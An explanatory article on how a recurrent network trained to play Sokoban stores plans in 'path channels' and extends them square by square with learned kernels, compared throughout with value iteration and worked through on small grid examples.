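# How a Sokoban network extends its plans, compared with value iteration

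## Sokoban, the network that plays it, and value iteration

Value iteration is a textbook planning algorithm. For every situation that can arise in a problem, it estimates the reward an agent can still collect from there. It improves these estimates through many small updates, each drawing only on situations one move away. Richard Bellman published the underlying theory in the 1950s, and it remains basic to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

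Neural networks sometimes learn something like a planning procedure without anyone programming one. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error alone, and it showed several behaviours that people expect of a planner. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that it stores its plan as directions attached to squares of the board, and that small learned filters extend the plan one square at a time.

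Both procedures therefore repeat local steps many times, but it is less clear whether they are the same algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the network's activations to a value function, with reservations. They did not compare the network's algorithm with value iteration, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Any further comparison has to rest on reasoning from how the two procedures work.

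### The game

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves an agent up, down, left or right. The agent pushes a box one square by walking into it, if the square beyond the box is free. It cannot pull boxes, and it can push only one at a time. The player wins by getting every box onto a target.

The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against the outer wall can move along it but never away from it. Pushing the first box to the nearest target may block the way for the others. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to stay fast as the puzzles grow.

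The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated for the original DeepMind work, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, so play happens on the inner 8×8 squares. The collection has three grades of difficulty. "Unfiltered" levels come straight from the generator, "medium" levels are those a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and "hard" levels are those a stronger network failed to solve in ten attempts.

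The network under study here is a later replication. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained it at the research organisation FAR.AI on 900,000 unfiltered levels, for about two billion moves. Its only guidance was a reward signal:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step | −0.1 |
| A box goes onto a target | +1 |
| A box comes off a target | −1 |
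| The last box is in place and the level ends | +10 |

The median solution length for the training levels is 30 steps. Solving such a level without taking a box off a target gives a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Apart from the discounting described below, only the step penalty favors short solutions over long ones. Guez and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.01 per step, so each step saved was worth ten times as much in the replication.

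### The network

The design is called DRC(3,3), for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM with three layers and three repeats. Earlier work had usually built some planning algorithm into the network's structure. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind chose a general design, with no special components for planning, to find out whether it would do as well. They trained the network model-free, giving it pictures of the board and rewards but no simulator of the rules with which to try out moves in advance.

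Most of the network's computation is convolutions. A convolution slides a small table of weights, called the kernel, over the grid. At each square, it outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in a small window around that square, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each grid of outputs is called a channel. The input is a picture with one pixel per square, and the pixel's colour shows whether the square is wall, floor, box, target or agent. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the picture into 32 channels.

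Next come three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit, meaning that it carries an internal state from one pass to the next, and a ConvLSTM is a version whose state has the layout of the board. Each layer here holds 32 channels of hidden state, $h$, and 32 of a second memory, $c$. On every pass the layer updates them by

$$c \leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two grids square by square. The four grids $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ are the gates. Each is a sum of 3×3 convolutions over the encoded picture, over the hidden state of the layer below, and over the layer's own hidden state from the previous pass, squashed into a fixed range. The second memory turns out to matter less than one might expect. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the old $c$ with its average at the start of every move, performance dropped by about 21%; the same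 treatment of $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left a network that solved nothing. Most of what persists from one pass to the next therefore travels in $h$.

One pass through the three layers is a tick, and the network runs three ticks for each move in the game. The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, so nine convolutional layers act in sequence before each move. A small fully connected network then reads the final hidden state and outputs a probability for each of the four moves and a single estimate, for the whole board, of the total future reward from the current position. Training uses this estimate as a baseline.

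A 3×3 kernel covers a square and its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one square per convolution, or nine squares over the nine convolutions in each move. That is enough to cross the 8×8 area in a straight line, but a box's route around obstacles can be much longer, and the network then needs the ticks of several moves to trace it.

Two parts of the design get around this limit, though neither could trace a route by itself. The encoder's kernels and a gate's own kernel together span a 9×9 window, so each square initially receives information about objects up to four squares away. The second part, called "pool-and-inject", computes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole grid between ticks and feeds the same weighted mixture of them back to every square. This can signal that something is active somewhere, but not where it is. Guez and colleagues removed it in one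 experiment and found slower early learning but the same final performance.

The finished network has about 1.29 million parameters and solves 99.3% of unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard levels. Giving it six extra rounds of computation on the opening picture, before the first move, raises its success rate to 81.3% on medium levels and 49.7% on hard ones. The board does not change during those rounds, so the gain must come from further computation on the same information. Guez and colleagues had measured a similar gain in their own networks and considered it one sign of planning.

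### Path channels

Researchers who looked for a plan inside such a network in 2024 and 2025 trained a small linear model (a probe) to predict, from the network's activations, which way a box would later leave each square. They took the probe's success as evidence that the activations contained this information. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probe was unnecessary because the plan can be read directly from individual channels.

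A path channel is a hidden-state channel whose activation at a square represents a future move in one direction from that square. Suppose a box has to go down twice and then right twice to reach its target. The "down" channel is active at the box's square and the one below it, and the "right" channel is active at the corner and the square after it. Following the active direction from square to square takes the box to the target, with no ordered list of moves stored. Reading the real channels requires small corrections, because many are offset by a square or two from the square they describe, and some mark a move with a negative activation instead of a positive one.

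The three layers have 96 hidden-state channels between them, and the researchers sorted all of them by hand:

| Group | What an activation stands for | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | A box's future move from that square | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Agent-movement | The agent's future move from that square | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
| Combined path | Moves in two or more directions | 29 |
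| Next action, on the grid | The agent's very next move, at its square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The same move, repeated over every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The researchers count the first three groups as the 59 path channels, so their term also covers channels that mix directions. The box-movement channels matter most for the comparison with value iteration, because they hold the routes from boxes to targets. The agent-movement channels copy those routes, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand, and add the walks between pushes. The next-action channels pick out the first step. Each direction has several channels, partly because some hold moves due soon and others hold later moves.

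The researchers sorted the channels by eye, so the labels might describe a pattern they hoped to find. As one check, they used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from a list of features. With only the visible contents of the board as features, the predictions for box-movement channels correlated at about 21% with the real activations. Adding the later moves of the boxes and agent raised this to 66%. For agent-movement channels, the correlation rose from 13% to 51%. These channels therefore carry information about future moves that the board does not show directly, although a linear fit with a correlation of 66% still leaves much of their activity unexplained.

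A stronger test erases what a group of channels has carried over from earlier moves. At each move, the researchers set the channels' stored values to zero and recomputed them from the previous picture alone, which kept them close to their values in normal play. On medium levels, doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, the researchers also tested 37 path channels drawn at random. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from the non-path channels. So the path channels hold most of the long-lasting information, though the 10.5% drop from the other channels is too large to dismiss.

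The ablation locates the memory but does not decode it. A network that used the same 59 channels to store, say, each square's distance from a target would also fail when someone wiped them. What bears on the meaning of the activations is an experiment that rewrites them. The researchers took 10,000 moves from the network's play, edited the activations to represent a different direction from the one the network was about to output, and counted how often the agent then moved in the new direction:

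| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, guided by the box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, guided by the agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels come just before the output, so their near-perfect scores are not very surprising. The 86.3% for box-movement channels is the important figure, since these channels hold the route. The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the output only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the count also includes cases where it is pushing one.

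For boxes, the channels have no clear lead over the probe in control. The probe's score of 82.5% already appears in the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, where it is a best-case score that counts an attempt as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked and led to no obvious dead end. Averaged over single attempts, the same probe succeeded only 49.3% of the time, in part because edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end often had no effect. The channels' 2025 score of 86.3% is also generous, since it too counts a success for any alternative direction. The margins of error of the two scores, about two points each way, overlap. The channels are simpler to use, because someone can read off the plan without fitting anything and then examine the weights that connect one channel to another. They are also clearly better than the probe at controlling the agent's own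 moves.

These findings come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each channel predicted future moves. Across the five networks, they found an average of about 27 box-movement channels and 7 agent-movement channels per network. On the network they had labelled by hand, the automatic method recovered the box and agent channels with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 73.7%, so the counts are approximate, but the general pattern looks stable. The account does not explain how the network switches from one box to another in mid-plan, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network settles on. The evidence also covers only one architecture and one game.

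### Value iteration

Value iteration is usually defined on a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$ (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, *Value Iteration Networks*, 2016). Taking action $a$ in state $s$ yields an immediate reward $R(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards for every step of delay. The Sokoban network was trained with $\gamma = 0.97$, so a reward 30 steps away counts for about 40% as much as an immediate one.

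The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward one can expect from it when acting as well as possible. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the same total for a given first action, with the best possible play afterwards. The two depend on each other. A state's value is the largest of its Q-values, and each Q-value is an immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Value iteration turns this relation into an update rule, the Bellman backup:

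$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_n(s')\big] \Big).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states, each weighted by its probability, and the expression in the large brackets is the current estimate of the Q-value. Value iteration starts from any guess, often zero everywhere, and applies the rule to all states repeatedly. The estimates converge to the true values as $n$ grows. An agent can then act well without further search by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In Sokoban a move has only one possible outcome, so the average is the value of that next state.

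Value iteration is hard to apply to Sokoban because a state is the whole position. On an empty 8×8 floor, the agent and four identical boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and exact value iteration would need an entry for each. A path channel has only one number per square. If we consider only one box and ignore the agent, the state is just the box's square, so the values form a grid like a path channel. This simplification removes much of what makes Sokoban hard, and its only purpose is to let us compare the two kinds of update.

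On such a grid the Bellman backup is itself a convolution followed by a maximum. Tamar and colleagues made this observation and built a network on it. Take the action "right". Its Q-value at a square depends on the value of the neighbour to the right, so a 3×3 kernel with the weight $\gamma$ on that neighbour and zeros elsewhere fetches exactly the number required. Each of the four actions has its own kernel and its own output channel, and that channel is a map of Q-values. Taking the largest of the four numbers at each square gives the new map of values. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, write the whole step in one line:

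$$V_{k+1} = \max_a \left( R^a + W_a * V_k \right),$$

where $*$ stands for convolution, $W_a$ is the kernel for action $a$ and $R^a$ is the map of rewards for that action. Value moves one square per backup, just as activation in the Sokoban network moves at most one square per convolution. The number of backups must therefore grow with the length of the path. Tamar and colleagues used 10 for 8×8 grids and 20 for 16×16 grids in their reinforcement-learning experiments.

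In their value iteration network, the kernels and the reward map are learned, while the maximum is fixed by the design. A kernel has the same weights at every square, so it cannot represent a wall at one square but not another. The trained network instead represented obstacles through the reward map, which was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

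Guez and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of network play. On 32×32 mazes, where the agent only has to walk to a goal, the value iteration network learned faster at first but ended up solving 97% of mazes, against 99% for DRC(3,3). In Sokoban it solved 56% of levels after a billion steps, against 99%. The mazes fit its structure because they have one state per square. It probably did worse in Sokoban partly because one value per square cannot represent a position with four boxes and an agent. The value iteration network was also far smaller, at about 62,500 parameters. We can infer little from this comparison about whether the DRC network's internal updates resemble Bellman backups, since a network that used a richer kind of backup could also outplay a basic value iteration network.

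### The values on a 3×3 grid

This small example of the backup, which comes from none of these papers, uses an open 3×3 grid with a box in the top-left square and a target in the bottom-right. Each move of the box gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the target adds 1. There is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), and a move off the grid leaves the box where it is. The example ignores where the agent must stand to push the box. In the real game, with walls around the grid, this box would be stuck in its corner.

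Every estimate starts at zero. The target keeps the value 0 throughout, because the reward comes on arrival and nothing follows it. The other squares with the same number of moves to the target always share the same value:

| Moves to the target | Start | Backup 1 | Backup 2 | Backup 3 | Backup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
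| 4 (the box) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

In the first backup, only the two squares next to the target have a move that reaches it, and their value becomes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Everywhere else, the best move incurs the 0.1 step penalty and leads to a square still valued at zero. The second backup gives the squares two moves away 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the correct values continue to spread from the target by one square per backup. The estimates for squares they haven't reached fall by 0.1 with each backup, because those estimates include only step penalties so far. The box's own square gets its correct value, 0.6, at the fourth backup, and a fifth changes nothing.

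At that point the "right" channel holds 0.6 at the box's square, which is the right-hand neighbour's 0.7 minus the step penalty. The "down" channel also holds 0.6, from the neighbour below. "Up" and "left", which waste a move, settle at 0.5. Six shortest routes lead from the box to the target, three starting with each of the tied moves, and the backup ranks them equally. An agent acting on these values needs another rule to break the tie, such as a coin toss.

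## How the kernels lengthen a plan one square at a time

On the same 3×3 grid, a finished plan in path channels takes only four activations. For the route along the top and then down the side, "right" is active at the box's square and the square to its right, and "down" is active at the top-right corner and the square below it. The input picture shows a box and a target but no route, so the network has to build these activations itself.

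Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the plan in the network's activations grows longer and better over the first few moves of a level. Thomas Bush and colleagues, who also used probes, saw plans grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Probes can show this growth but not its cause, so in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), another version of the *Path Channels* paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the kernels, the trained weights that connect one path channel to another. Some of these, which they call plan-extension kernels, carry activation from one square of a path to the next.

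### What the kernels feed into

Path channels belong to the hidden state $h$ of the ConvLSTM layers, so any lengthening has to happen when a layer updates $h$. Each of the four gates starts from a weighted sum of the same inputs. For a gate $g$, which can be $i$, $j$, $f$ or $o$,

$$x_g = A_g * e + B_g * h_{\text{below}} + C_g * h_{\text{prev}} + b_g.$$

Here $e$ is the encoded picture, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the hidden state of the layer below, $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, and $b_g$ is a constant. The gates are then

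$$i = \tanh(x_i), \quad j = \sigma(x_j), \quad f = \sigma(x_f), \quad o = \tanh(x_o).$$

$\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. So $i$ and $o$ can be negative, while $j$ and $f$ can only control how much passes through.

$A_g$, $B_g$ and $C_g$ are sets of 3×3 kernels, with one kernel for every pair of input and output channels. The sets $B$ and $C$, which connect hidden channels to hidden channels, contain about 25,000 kernels over the four gates and three layers, too many to interpret without the channel labels. A researcher who knows which channels stand for "a box goes right from here" can pick out the few kernels that connect them.

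The researchers also simplified the update. Besides the 21% drop for the old $c$, they measured a drop of only 2.66% when they replaced the forget gate $f$ with its average in the same way. They therefore replaced the product of $f$ and the old $c$ with a constant, $\mu$:

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j).$$

This shortcut leaves out some of what the network does. A loss of 21% suggests that some levels depend on the second memory, and the average replaced $c$ only once per move, so $c$ could still accumulate over the three ticks within a move. The forget gate also clearly helps the signal for the coming move build up in the next-action channels. For the path channels, though, the simplified formula covers most of what happens and is much easier to reason about.

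As a made-up example, suppose the kernels give both $i$ and $o$ an input of 1 at some square and give $j$ an input of 2, and $\mu$ is zero. Then $i$ and $o$ are 0.76, $j$ is 0.88, and $h$ is about 0.45, so the square has joined the path. If another kernel adds −1 to the input of $o$, then $o$ and $h$ both fall to zero, whatever the values of the other gates, and the extension is cancelled. If it adds −2 instead, $h$ changes sign to −0.45.

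### The first activations

A kernel that lengthens paths needs something to lengthen. The first activations come from the picture, through the encoder.

The encoder's two convolutional layers have 4×4 kernels and no squashing function between them. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the researchers could combine the two encoder kernels and a gate's 3×3 kernel into a single 9×9 filter. Apart from small errors at the edges of the board, the combined filter gives the picture's exact contribution to each gate of each channel.

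Targets are red, the agent is green and boxes are brown, so the red, green and blue weights of a filter show which object raises or lowers a channel and how far away that object must be. In the first layer, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the filters for box-movement channels respond to an object a few squares away along the channel's axis. The activated squares lie in the direction of movement from a box or the agent, and in the opposite direction from a target. The "down" channels, for example, become active below a box and above a target, since a box that reaches a target by moving down must come from the square above it. There are exceptions, such as one "right" channel whose filter starts paths only on the squares of the box and the agent.

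The network applies the same filter across the whole board, so it produces these first fragments for every box and target at once. They are rough guesses, because a single weighted sum can go up for a box and down for a wall but cannot follow a route around an obstacle. The encoded picture enters every gate again at each tick, so the network keeps renewing the fragments while it extends them.

### Straight on or around a corner

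An activation in the "right" channel at some square stands for a push that takes the box from that square to its right-hand neighbour. If the box keeps going right, its next push starts from that neighbour. Forward extension therefore copies the activation one square to the right. When a kernel computes the new "right" activation at a square, it does this by having a positive weight on the left-hand neighbour. Backward extension works from the other end. If the box leaves a square by moving right, it may well have arrived there by moving right, so the kernel has a positive weight on the right-hand neighbour and copies the activation one square to the left:

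$$\text{forward: } \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ w&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{backward: } \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&w\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These are idealised versions of the linear kernels for "right", where $w$ is a positive weight. The kernels for the other directions are rotations of the same pattern. Separate kernels extend the plan forward and backward.

Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. Consider the kernel that reads "right" and writes "down". A box that has just moved right into a square can go down from there, so "right" at the left-hand neighbour supports "down" here. That is a forward turn. A box that moves down out of this square can go right from the square below, so "right" at the square below also supports "down" here. That is a backward turn. Both weights fit into one kernel:

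$$\text{"right" to "down": } \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ v&0&0\\ 0&v&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same turn kernel handles both the forward and the backward turn. Each of the four directions has two directions perpendicular to it, so a complete set has eight kinds of turn and four kinds of straight continuation.

The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path grows fastest in the direction it already runs, and turns become important mainly where it can't continue. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the same order in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk: the kernels first extend the plan along each direction, then add turns near walls or near squares where a perpendicular direction is active. The second kind of turn joins a horizontal fragment to a vertical one.

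The kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, but not how the agent moves between pushes. To switch from pushing a box right to pushing it down, the agent has to walk from the box's left side to the square above it. The turn kernel has the same weights even if a wall fills that square or another box blocks the way there, so any correction has to come from elsewhere in the network.

The agent-movement channels have similar linear extension kernels of their own, which extend the agent's route from its position to the box and from the box back towards the agent.

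### Where a path stops

An extension kernel has no mechanism for stopping at the end of a path. Convolving a complete rightward path with the forward and backward kernels produces activation beyond both ends, at the target and at the box. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in one of the second layer's box-right channels by separating the input to the $o$ gate by its origin. The encoder and the first layer's target channels added negative amounts at the same places, which cancelled this extra activation.

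The target channels belong to the "entity" group. A linear regression on the board's visible contents alone predicts this group's channels with a correlation of about 71%, far better than it predicts box-movement channels. This makes the target channels a natural source for a signal about fixed features of the level. Similar negative contributions stop paths at walls and next to boxes, and the agent's paths stop at the squares of the boxes and the agent.

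At walls, the negative contribution to $o$ can be strong enough to make the path channel negative. The extension kernels then carry this negative activation back along the path, removing part of the plan in a process called pruning.

Cancellation also keeps the plan up to date while the agent plays. After each move, the network receives a new image with the agent, and perhaps a box, one square further on. Some of the combined encoder filters respond to the agent or box with the opposite sign to the plan's activation, which removes the move just made from the path channels. Otherwise, the path channels would still represent a push from a square that the box has already left.

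### The kernels on the 3×3 grid

This example uses the grid from the previous section, with squares A, B, C along the top row, D, E, F along the middle and G, H, I along the bottom. The box is on A and the target is on I. The weights below are invented for illustration, and the rule is simpler than the real gated update.

Suppose the encoder has set "right" to 1 at A, because a box is there, and "down" to 1 at F, because F is just above the target. At each update, an activation keeps its value and gains 0.8 times what a linear kernel carries to it and 0.3 times what a turn kernel carries to it. It loses 1 if the move would push the box into a wall, off the target or back onto A. The result is then clipped to the range 0 to 1.

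| Square and channel | Start | After one update | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "right" | 1 | 1 | None |
| B, "right" | 0 | 0.8 | Forward linear extension from A |
| C, "down" | 0 | 0.8 | Backward linear extension from F |
| F, "down" | 1 | 1 | None |
| B, "down" | 0 | 0.3 | Forward turn from A |
| E, "right" | 0 | 0.3 | Backward turn from F |
| I, "down" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 by forward extension from F, less 1 at the target |

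All other activations stay at zero. Extending the plan once from each end completes the route right, right, down, down. Starting from the box alone would have taken three updates, one each to reach B, turn the corner at C and reach F.

The turn kernels have also completed a second route, A to B to E to F to I, which zigzags down to the target. It is as short as the first, but its two middle moves have activations of only 0.3. This difference in activation comes entirely from the choice of weights, since linear extension produced the middle of the first route and turns produced the middle of the second.

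In the second update, the turn kernels also link the two halves of the stronger route, which then strengthen each other. "Right" at B adds 0.24 to "down" at C, and "down" at C adds 0.24 to "right" at B. The zigzag's middle activations also grow, reaching 0.69 at the second update and the cap of 1 at the third, when B has both "right" and "down" at full strength. The real network avoids this through winner-takes-all, in which path channels at the same square inhibit each other.

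On a board this small, the real encoder could produce much of the plan by itself, because the whole grid fits inside its 9×9 window. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something like this on a larger test level that also had two equally good routes around a rectangle. The encoder had already made parts of both routes visible at the second tick of the first move, and the kernels then extended them until the second tick of the third move.

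### Several squares per move

A 3×3 kernel moves activation at most one square, but the network can apply such kernels several times before each move. An activation that the first layer extends by one square can pass to the second layer, which extends it by another, and then to the third. For this to work, the layers need their own path channels for the same direction. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as one reason why the network has so many channels that appear to duplicate one another. Counting the box-movement channels that they labelled by hand, layer by layer, gives:

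| Direction | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only "left" and "right" have box-movement channels in all three layers. The network may use its combined-path channels to make up for the missing "up" and "down" channels, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

As evidence of fast growth, the researchers point to a 20×20 level in which the plan reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target near the start of play. They write that this took four steps, but the picture's caption dates it to the first tick of the second move, which is the fourth tick. The plan therefore grew by about two squares per move if the text is right, or about two squares per tick if the caption is. In either case, the encoder could have supplied up to four of the squares, so the kernels probably extended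 the plan more slowly than this. Both rates are also below the maximum of one square per convolution. The activation that reaches a new square may be too weak at first to extend the plan further.

The network has more time to extend its plan when the agent delays. The trained agent often walks in circles near the start of a level before it pushes a box. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the median cycle starts at the fourth step. Each extra move reduces the reward by 0.1 and gives the network three more ticks on almost the same board. The plan also changes faster during these moves than at other times. Solving the level earns 10 points, so a few moves of delay are worth the lost reward if they let a path reach its target.

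Extra layers and extra repeats can partly substitute for each other. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents that carried a state from move to move with agents that did not, using roughly equal amounts of computation. All of them had an architecture inspired by the DRC. The recurrent agents did best with two to four layers. The non-recurrent agents kept benefiting from depth, and with the most computation they were still improving at 16 layers. The best recurrent agent had four layers and earned a higher return than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. These results are consistent with a path that can grow over time as well as through layers. But the experiment measured only performance, so it does not show that these agents contain extension kernels.

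### Shifted channels and negative signs

Reading a path from the real channels requires correcting for each channel's offset from the board. To find the offsets, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted linear regressions for each channel using the board's contents and future moves, trying every combination of vertical and horizontal shifts of up to two squares. They kept the shift with the smallest error, then checked the results by eye. Only 25 of the 96 channels line up exactly with the board, and nearly all the others are one square off in one or both directions.

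These shifts change what a kernel looks like. Suppose one "right" channel stores its activations in the correct place and a second stores them one square too far left. A kernel that extends a plan forward from the first channel to the second has to move the activation one square right for the extension and one square left for the shift. The two moves cancel, so the weight sits in the middle of the kernel, and someone who ignored the shift would conclude that the kernel moves nothing.

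The shift also limits which extensions are possible. Between these two channels, a 3×3 kernel can carry an activation up to two squares forward on the real board, but not backward. A kernel from the second channel to the first can extend backward but not forward. This may be part of why the network has separate kernels for forward and backward extension, although the researchers do not draw that connection.

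One of the main "down" channels for boxes marks a future push with a negative activation, while the agent channel that copies it marks the same push with a positive one. The gates convert the sign. The kernels for $i$ and $o$ have positive weights, so a negative activation makes both gates negative, and their product is positive. The kernels for $j$ and $f$ have negative weights, because those gates can't go below zero and have to open when the input is negative. With the made-up numbers from earlier, inputs of −1 to both $i$ and $o$ give $h = 0.45$, the same as inputs of +1.

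### Evidence and limits

The patterns above are idealised. When the researchers displayed every kernel that connects one "down" box channel to another, with the shifts corrected, many but not most had the ideal pattern. Their picture of the agent channels' extension kernels is an average over channels.

Several channels carry similar activations, so a square receives the sum of many kernels, and that sum can have a clean shape even if the individual kernels do not. Some kernels may also have other functions, such as preserving an existing path. But the gates squash and multiply their inputs, so an average kernel describes the network's behaviour only approximately. Multiplying all the kernels in $B$ and $C$ by a constant (weight steering) made plans reach further on large boards. This supports the claim that these sets of kernels extend plans, but it cannot isolate the effect of the kernels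 that follow the ideal pattern.

Beyond the encoder's window, a DRC network can pass information about position between squares only through its 3×3 kernels, so it must build any longer path in small steps. Four more networks with different starting weights also developed path channels, which is evidence that they extend plans too. But training determines what the kernels carry and which continuations they favour, so the channels alone aren't enough to determine those networks' exact weights or whether straight continuation is always stronger than turning.

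In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues say they are fairly confident that their results would hold for any DRC(3,3) network trained on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, but they cannot prove it. They note that different groups have independently trained such networks and found similar performance and a similar benefit from extra computation. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because networks with different internal procedures could reach the same scores. The later training runs with other starting weights are better evidence, at least for the path channels.

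They do not claim this for other designs. A transformer, a convolutional network without recurrence or an LSTM without a grid layout might learn a different algorithm, and so might the same network trained on another game. A transformer can pass information between distant squares in one layer, so it would not need to lengthen a path one square at a time.

The researchers also tried several standard methods for analysing networks, including pruning the network down to its essential weights, automated searches for the connections behind a behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. These methods did not work well, so the account depends heavily on people inspecting channels and kernels, backed by experiments that change particular activations or weights. The researchers describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering, and some of the gaps concern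 how plans grow. Plans tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The linear and turn kernels do not explain this tendency, because they have the same weights everywhere on the board and would extend a path just as readily away from a target as towards it.

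## Two readings: values being passed, or a plan being completed

The way activation moves from square to square is consistent with two readings of what it represents. The activations at a square, at least one for each direction, could be estimates of how good each push would be. The kernels would then pass values around the board, much as the Bellman backup does. The activations could also record the pieces of a route that the network has found so far and is joining up. Researchers have described the network both ways, and the team that reverse-engineered it used both descriptions in the same paper.

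### The activations as a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues gave the first reading in the subtitle of the June 2025 version of their paper, "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban". An RNN is a recurrent neural network, and a transition model predicts which state follows from an action. In this reading, the path activations were the value function.

In an appendix they explain what they mean by the term. A search algorithm, they write, needs four things:

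1. A representation of states.
2. A transition model, which gives the states that each action leads to.
3. A heuristic, which decides which states to explore next.
4. A value function, which decides which plan to choose when the search ends.

Algorithms differ in the number they use to decide. A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes, compares the lengths of the paths it has found. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses estimated values that it passes back from the positions it tries. The chess engine Stockfish applies a learned evaluation to the last position of each line of play.

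The appendix defines a value only by what the number does, so anything that determines which plan survives can count. In reinforcement learning, a number that does not measure expected future reward is not a value, even if it is useful for choosing. The first reading is therefore much easier to defend under the appendix's definition than under the one used in value iteration.

The first reason to read the activations as values is that they are laid out like Q-values. An activation in a "right" channel belongs to a box on a certain square and a push to the right, just as a Q-value belongs to a state and a first action. The value iteration network also has a separate Q-value channel for each direction, like the path channels. In the published version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare the activations to a Q function, a term they consider more precise than "value function".

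The activations also have positive sources at targets and negative sources at obstacles, like the value iteration network's learned reward map. The researchers describe the extension kernels as propagating this reward information forward and backward. The activation at a square can therefore depend on what lies at the far end of the path, as pruning shows.

Finally, the network uses the activations to choose between conflicting directions at a square. The direction with the stronger activation generally suppresses the other, much as an agent with a table of Q-values picks the action with the largest value. In the June abstract, the researchers called the activations analogous to a value function because their sizes determine when the network backtracks and which branch of a plan survives.

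They had already qualified the analogy in that version. The network considers each box separately instead of representing the whole position as one state, and each layer has its own plan and its own values. They also remarked that a plan's effective value is an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment. A program that compares two plans would normally store a score for each and pick the plan with the higher one. The network stores no single score for a plan. Whether it keeps a plan depends on how strong the plan's activations are once all the influences on them have settled.

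In an invented example, two neighbouring squares lie on the same path. At each update, each square's activation becomes half of its neighbour's plus a steady input of 0.4 from the picture. Starting from zero, both activations rise through 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 and settle at 0.8. If an obstacle lowers the second square's input to −0.2, the second square's activation settles at 0 and the first square's at 0.4, although the first square's own input has not changed. The first square's activation results from the two squares' effects on each other, not from a score assigned to it.

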